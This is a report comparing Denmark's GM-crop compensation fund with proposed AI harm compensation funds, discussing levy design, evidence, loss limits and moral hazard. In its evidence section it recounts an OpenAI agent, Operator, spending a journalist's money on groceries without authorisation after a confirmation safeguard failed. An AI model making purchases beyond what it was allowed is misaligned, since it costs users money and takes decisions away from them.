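Portugal's fund offers more practical experience, because Portuguese farmers have grown several thousand hectares of MON810 maize in a typical year. The government created the fund in 2007 and put the charge on GM seed instead of land. A government can collect a seed levy from a small number of sellers, and farmers can't avoid it by failing to report a field. Denmark would have had a partial safeguard against unreported fields, since seed suppliers must report their sales and the agency can compare the two registers. Under both schemes, growers who plant more contribute more, and careful growers get no discount. On 5,000 hectares, the Danish levy would raise 500,000 kroner a year, enough for about 34 claims like the one in the maize example.

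Farmers in Western Australia were already growing GM canola, a type of oilseed rape, so the state had a more immediate interest in compensation than Denmark did. The Danish officials could explain their rules to the state's parliamentary committee but had no experience of applying them. The committee reported in 2019 and did not recommend a compensation fund, so farmers still had to seek compensation through the ordinary courts.

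## Proposals for AI compensation funds, compared with the Danish scheme

Since 2021, several researchers have proposed funds that would pay victims of AI harm without a lawsuit. They drew on oil-spill, vaccine, nuclear and financial schemes. None appears to cite the Danish scheme, so the comparison below is this report's own.

### What the proposals would do

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails, because courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways that nobody could foresee. Each sector would have its own scheme, which AI companies would have to join and pay into in advance. A scheme would pay when the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too costly or complex. A victim who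 accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

A fund that pays only when a lawsuit would have failed has a harder test to apply than the Danish scheme, where an official mostly needs a map and a laboratory result. Someone has to judge how the lawsuit would have ended before the fund can pay, which brings back part of the legal inquiry that the fund should spare the victim.

A 2024 proposal avoids this difficulty by covering certain injuries regardless of whether a lawsuit would be likely to succeed. The fund would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and victims would not have to show a defect. The system's provider would contribute to the fund, or its distributor would if the provider is outside the EU. Ordinary liability law would still govern property damage and purely financial losses.

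*Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) proposes that the state pay only for harm from AI systems tested in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision and temporarily relaxed rules. Tran argues mainly that a government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for its risks. The scheme would run alongside strict liability for the companies. Tran's shorter paper in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025) leaves open whether the scheme should eventually supplement lawsuits or replace them.

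Tran (2026) is warier of public money in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, which deals with cross-border harm and proposes no specific design. Tran warns that state backing could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, but makes an exception for activities in which governments are deeply involved, including sandboxes. The two positions are therefore compatible.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision. One option Haykel discusses is an industry-funded scheme that pays once it has verified that harm occurred and falls into a covered category. A pure version would set liability aside, but Haykel thinks hybrids that keep some liability may be more practical. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, uses a Vermont law on recovering the costs of climate change as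 a model. Frazier wants to prepare state governments for AI worst cases and to hold accountable the AI labs and hurried corporate adopters that contribute to them.

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | Can the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | GM growers, with the state covering any shortfall | GM material in the harvest and a matching GM crop nearby | Yes, for losses above the payment |
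| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies | Unforeseeable harm, or a case too costly or complex for court | Not after accepting an award |
| The 2024 design | Providers or distributors of high-risk AI | Death or injury from a high-risk system | Yes, for property and financial losses |
| Tran, on sandboxes | The state | Harm from an AI system tested in a sandbox | Left open |
| Haykel | The AI industry | Verified harm in a covered category | In the hybrid versions |

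### The oil-spill and vaccine funds

Under the international oil-spill conventions, the owner of a leaking tanker is strictly liable up to a limit, and a fund pays if the owner is not liable, cannot pay or owes less than the damage. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund, paying by the tonne. The United States has its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. According to Haykel, it pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to get the money back. This is close to the Danish system of recourse.

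The US created its vaccine injury programme in 1986, after lawsuits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine had left only one American producer by 1984. A tax on vaccine doses funds the programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion.

The vaccine case is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Congress acted because vaccine makers were leaving the market, whereas Tran concedes that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI innovation. A better justification for an AI fund is that some victims cannot get compensation.

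### EU liability law in December 2026

The number of such victims in Europe depends partly on a new Product Liability Directive, which counts AI and other software as products. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), and the new rules apply to products placed on the market from that date, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025).

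Claimants also get help with evidence. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence in litigation, and another law firm, Reed Smith, points to rebuttable presumptions in the claimant's favour. Claimants can recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy.

The directive still doesn't cover some victims. It deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably doesn't cover someone whose money an AI agent merely spends. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so part of the gap that worried Erdélyi and Erdélyi remains.

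The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in AI claims, but withdrew it in February 2025, as Tran recounts. Outside product liability, national law still largely governs AI claims, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. A European with a purely financial loss and no contract to rely on may therefore have to prove that somebody was at fault, much like the Danish maize farmer.

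### Which AI harms leave evidence

A Danish laboratory can identify which GM crop got into a harvest and measure how much of it is there. A few AI harms leave almost equally good evidence. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged the agent into an online grocery account but had not authorised it to buy anything by itself, as Haykel recounts. OpenAI's safeguard, which should have made the agent ask first, failed. A bank statement shows the exact amount of such a loss, and the agent's log should show what the user asked for and whether anyone confirmed the order.

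An AI developer's log is still weaker evidence than a harvest sample. In Denmark an official or authorised sampler takes the sample, but AI developers keep their own logs, so a fund would need a legal right to see them and some assurance that nobody had altered them. Whether a user gave permission is also partly a matter of interpretation, unlike a GM content of 1.5%. A request to find cheap eggs doesn't authorise a purchase, but a request to sort out Friday's dinner might.

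Bad advice from a company's chatbot can also leave good evidence. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The advice and the fare difference were easy to establish, and a Canadian tribunal ruled for him in 2024. A fund would have added little except speed, because Moffatt knew who had misled him and won under ordinary law.

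Suppose a bank's AI system has learned a bias from old lending data and refuses someone a loan. The records show the refusal, but not whether an unbiased system would have approved the same person. A statistical study might find that the system turns down too many applicants from one district without identifying which of them lost a loan through bias. Tran gives credit scoring as an example of harm that can be hard even to define, since a decision may be legally defensible and still do damage. Harm from disinformation is even harder to attribute, because the text may not show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

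Denmark's scheme uses distance in place of proof of where the contamination came from. The US vaccine programme uses time similarly, presuming that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they began within a set period after the dose. Both rules require some knowledge of how the harm occurs. Biased lending has no established equivalent of the 225-metre distance. A fund could create one, for example by paying everyone a faulty system rejected in a given month, but it would then pay many people any bank would have refused.

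An AI fund that wanted a Danish-style test would do best to start with unauthorised payments. Haykel suggests a pilot of roughly this kind, for AI financial agents, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. (Fowler's eggs might not qualify.)

### What to charge the levy on

Growers can easily measure the area they plant and report it in advance, and that area is somewhat related to how much pollen a farm releases. It is hard to find a quantity for AI that has all three properties.

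A levy could be based on the computing power used to train a model, though none of the proposals above suggests this. Few companies train the largest models, and they know how much computing they use. But a model trained once may serve a thousand people or a hundred million, so the computing used in training is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Revenue is easier to audit, but a company that gives its model away earns little from it directly, and a company with high prices would pay more for the same risk.

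A levy on AI use would be the closest equivalent to levies on hectares, tonnes of oil and vaccine doses. For shopping agents, a fund could base the levy on the number or total value of the payments they make. But only whoever runs the system can count those payments, and people can run a downloadable model on their own machines without reporting anything.

The choice of what to base the levy on can greatly change what each developer owes. Suppose a fund must raise €10 million from two developers with equal revenue. The first used nine times as much computing power in training as the second, but the second's agents make four times as many payments.

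| Levy base | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | €9 million | €1 million |
| Revenue | €5 million | €5 million |
| Payments made by agents | €2 million | €8 million |

If the fund covers unauthorised payments, the last row is probably nearest to the claims it will receive.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest setting contributions sector by sector, using criteria such as the compensation victims could expect to win in court. This would track risk better than any of the three bases, but hardly anyone has the necessary figures yet.

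A government must also be able to collect a levy from those who owe it. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model whose weights anyone can download. The company's own government could easily charge it but would struggle to charge the American developer. Tran worries that charging only the local company could be harsh if it is small. A threshold like the oil-spill fund's, which exempts importers below 150,000 tonnes, would partly address this, but the Danish scheme has none.

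### How large the losses can get

The Danish scheme mainly pays the difference between two crop prices, and that difference can't exceed the value of the harvest. Payouts from a fund for unauthorised payments by an AI agent would similarly be limited to the money the agent spent.

Compensation for personal injury has no clear ceiling, because care can last for decades and a lost limb has no market price. Injuries may also take years to appear. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents generally allows ten years for property claims, and a later protocol allows thirty for personal injury. A deadline as short as Denmark's would exclude many claims for injuries that appear late. Haykel would set compensation by category of harm, which keeps costs predictable but pays some victims less than they lost. Denmark lets claimants sue for the rest, and an AI fund could easily do the same, but those lawsuits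 would be as hard as they are without a fund.

Many AI losses can also occur at once. A storm contaminates the farms it crosses, but thousands of products can depend on one AI model, and Tran points out that an error in the model can spread through all of them. If a faulty update led a million agents to spend €30 each without permission, the claims would total €30 million, or three years' income for a fund collecting €10 million a year. The Danish Act has no rule for rationing payments, which hardly mattered for a few maize fields but would matter a lot for an AI fund.

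For very large losses, Tran considers the layers of funding used in nuclear insurance. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds at least another €500 million, and the participating states together at least €300 million more. Layers make it clear in advance who pays when one source runs out. Tran sees obstacles to copying them, since countries with little capital or weak insurance markets could not meet such minimums, and governments might disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

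Even €1.5 billion would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Haykel sets catastrophic harm aside. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought in 2021 that a crisis big enough to exhaust such schemes was very unlikely, and saw no need for public money. Their design depends heavily on that judgement, because an industry fund is weakest when its contributors are in trouble. A levy is unsuitable for this kind of risk because the companies that owe the money might not survive the event, and no payment can make up for a large number of deaths.

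Nobody yet knows how large the ordinary losses from AI would be. Haykel calls the lack of loss data a critical bottleneck, since administrators who guess the contribution rate may run out of money or overcharge the industry. Haykel proposes a federal programme for reporting AI incidents, combined with small pilots. An AI pilot should provide loss data faster than the Danish scheme could, because people already use AI agents and could claim from the start. It might also provide better data than a reporting programme alone, since victims have more reason to report a loss if they could be compensated for it.

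### Who still has a reason to take care

A fund can create moral hazard, which means that a party has less reason to take care when others pay for its mistakes. The size of this effect depends heavily on how the fund charges its contributors, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Developer A and Developer B each run agents that make 10 million payments a year. A's agents cause €0.2 million in unauthorised payments and B's cause €1.8 million. The fund compensates every victim and charges 10 cents per payment, so each developer pays €1 million. B could install a better safeguard for €0.8 million a year, which would cut the losses from its agents to €0.6 million. The safeguard is worth having because it would prevent €1.2 million of harm, which is more than it costs.

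If the levy stays at 10 cents, B gains nothing by installing it. If the fund lowers the rate to match the smaller claims, each developer's levy falls to €0.4 million. B has spent €0.8 million to save €0.6 million, and A has also saved €0.6 million without doing anything. With more developers in the fund, B's share of the saving would be smaller.

Risk-based rates change this by making each developer pay for the losses its own agents cause. B then pays €1.8 million without the safeguard, or €1.4 million with it (€0.6 million in levy and €0.8 million for the safeguard).

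Recourse can have a similar effect under a flat levy. Suppose the fund proves that B was at fault for lacking the safeguard and recovers from it the €1.2 million in claims that the safeguard would have prevented. The developers split the remaining €0.8 million equally, so B pays €1.6 million in all. With the safeguard, B would pay €1.2 million.

| How the fund charges | A pays, if B has no safeguard | B pays without the safeguard | B pays with it, including its cost |
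|---|---|---|---|
| Flat levy, adjusted to claims | €1.0 million | €1.0 million | €1.2 million |
| Risk-based levy | €0.2 million | €1.8 million | €1.4 million |
| Flat levy with recourse | €0.4 million | €1.6 million | €1.2 million |

(The figures leave out administration and lawyers' fees.)

Denmark chose the combination in the last row, which works only if the state wins its recourse claims often enough. If the fund in the example recovered a third of the €1.2 million, B would pay €1.2 million with or without the safeguard. The Danish planting rules make fault easier to prove, but Haykel notes that AI development has no such clear standards, so courts lack a baseline for reasonable care. An AI fund that copied Danish recourse without such rules could produce a result close to the first row. The new Product Liability Directive would probably not help with unauthorised payments, but it might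 help with injuries if national law let the fund take over the victim's claim, because the fund would then have to prove a defect instead of fault.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi strongly favour risk-based contributions. They admit that these are complicated, and suggest borrowing methods that financial regulators use to judge how much risk a bank poses to its guarantee fund. Past claims alone would be a poor guide to risk, since a new company has none and a developer may replace its model within a year. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want membership to be compulsory. In the example, A pays €1 million under a flat levy, but the fund spends only €0.2 million on A's victims. If membership were voluntary, A would leave, and B's levy would have to rise to €1.8 million.

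Haykel responds to the problem of moral hazard by keeping liability in some form. The US oil-spill fund pays first and pursues the polluter afterwards, and no-fault car insurance in some American states still allows lawsuits over severe injuries. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object to recourse because investigating who caused the harm adds cost and delay, until the scheme looks much like litigation. The investigation does add cost, but when the fund pays the victim first, as in Denmark, only the fund has to wait for the outcome.

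Tran argues instead that compensation and deterrence are separate aims, so a state can pay the victims and still discourage carelessness by other means. Companies that fear lawsuits less might also be more open about failures, and regulators would learn from claims data which systems were dangerous. This argument is sound in principle but harder to rely on in a sandbox, because Tran also reports that EU authorities can waive administrative fines for participants who follow their guidance. If the state both pays the victim and waives the fine, the company's main remaining reasons to be careful are its own strict liability and its reputation.
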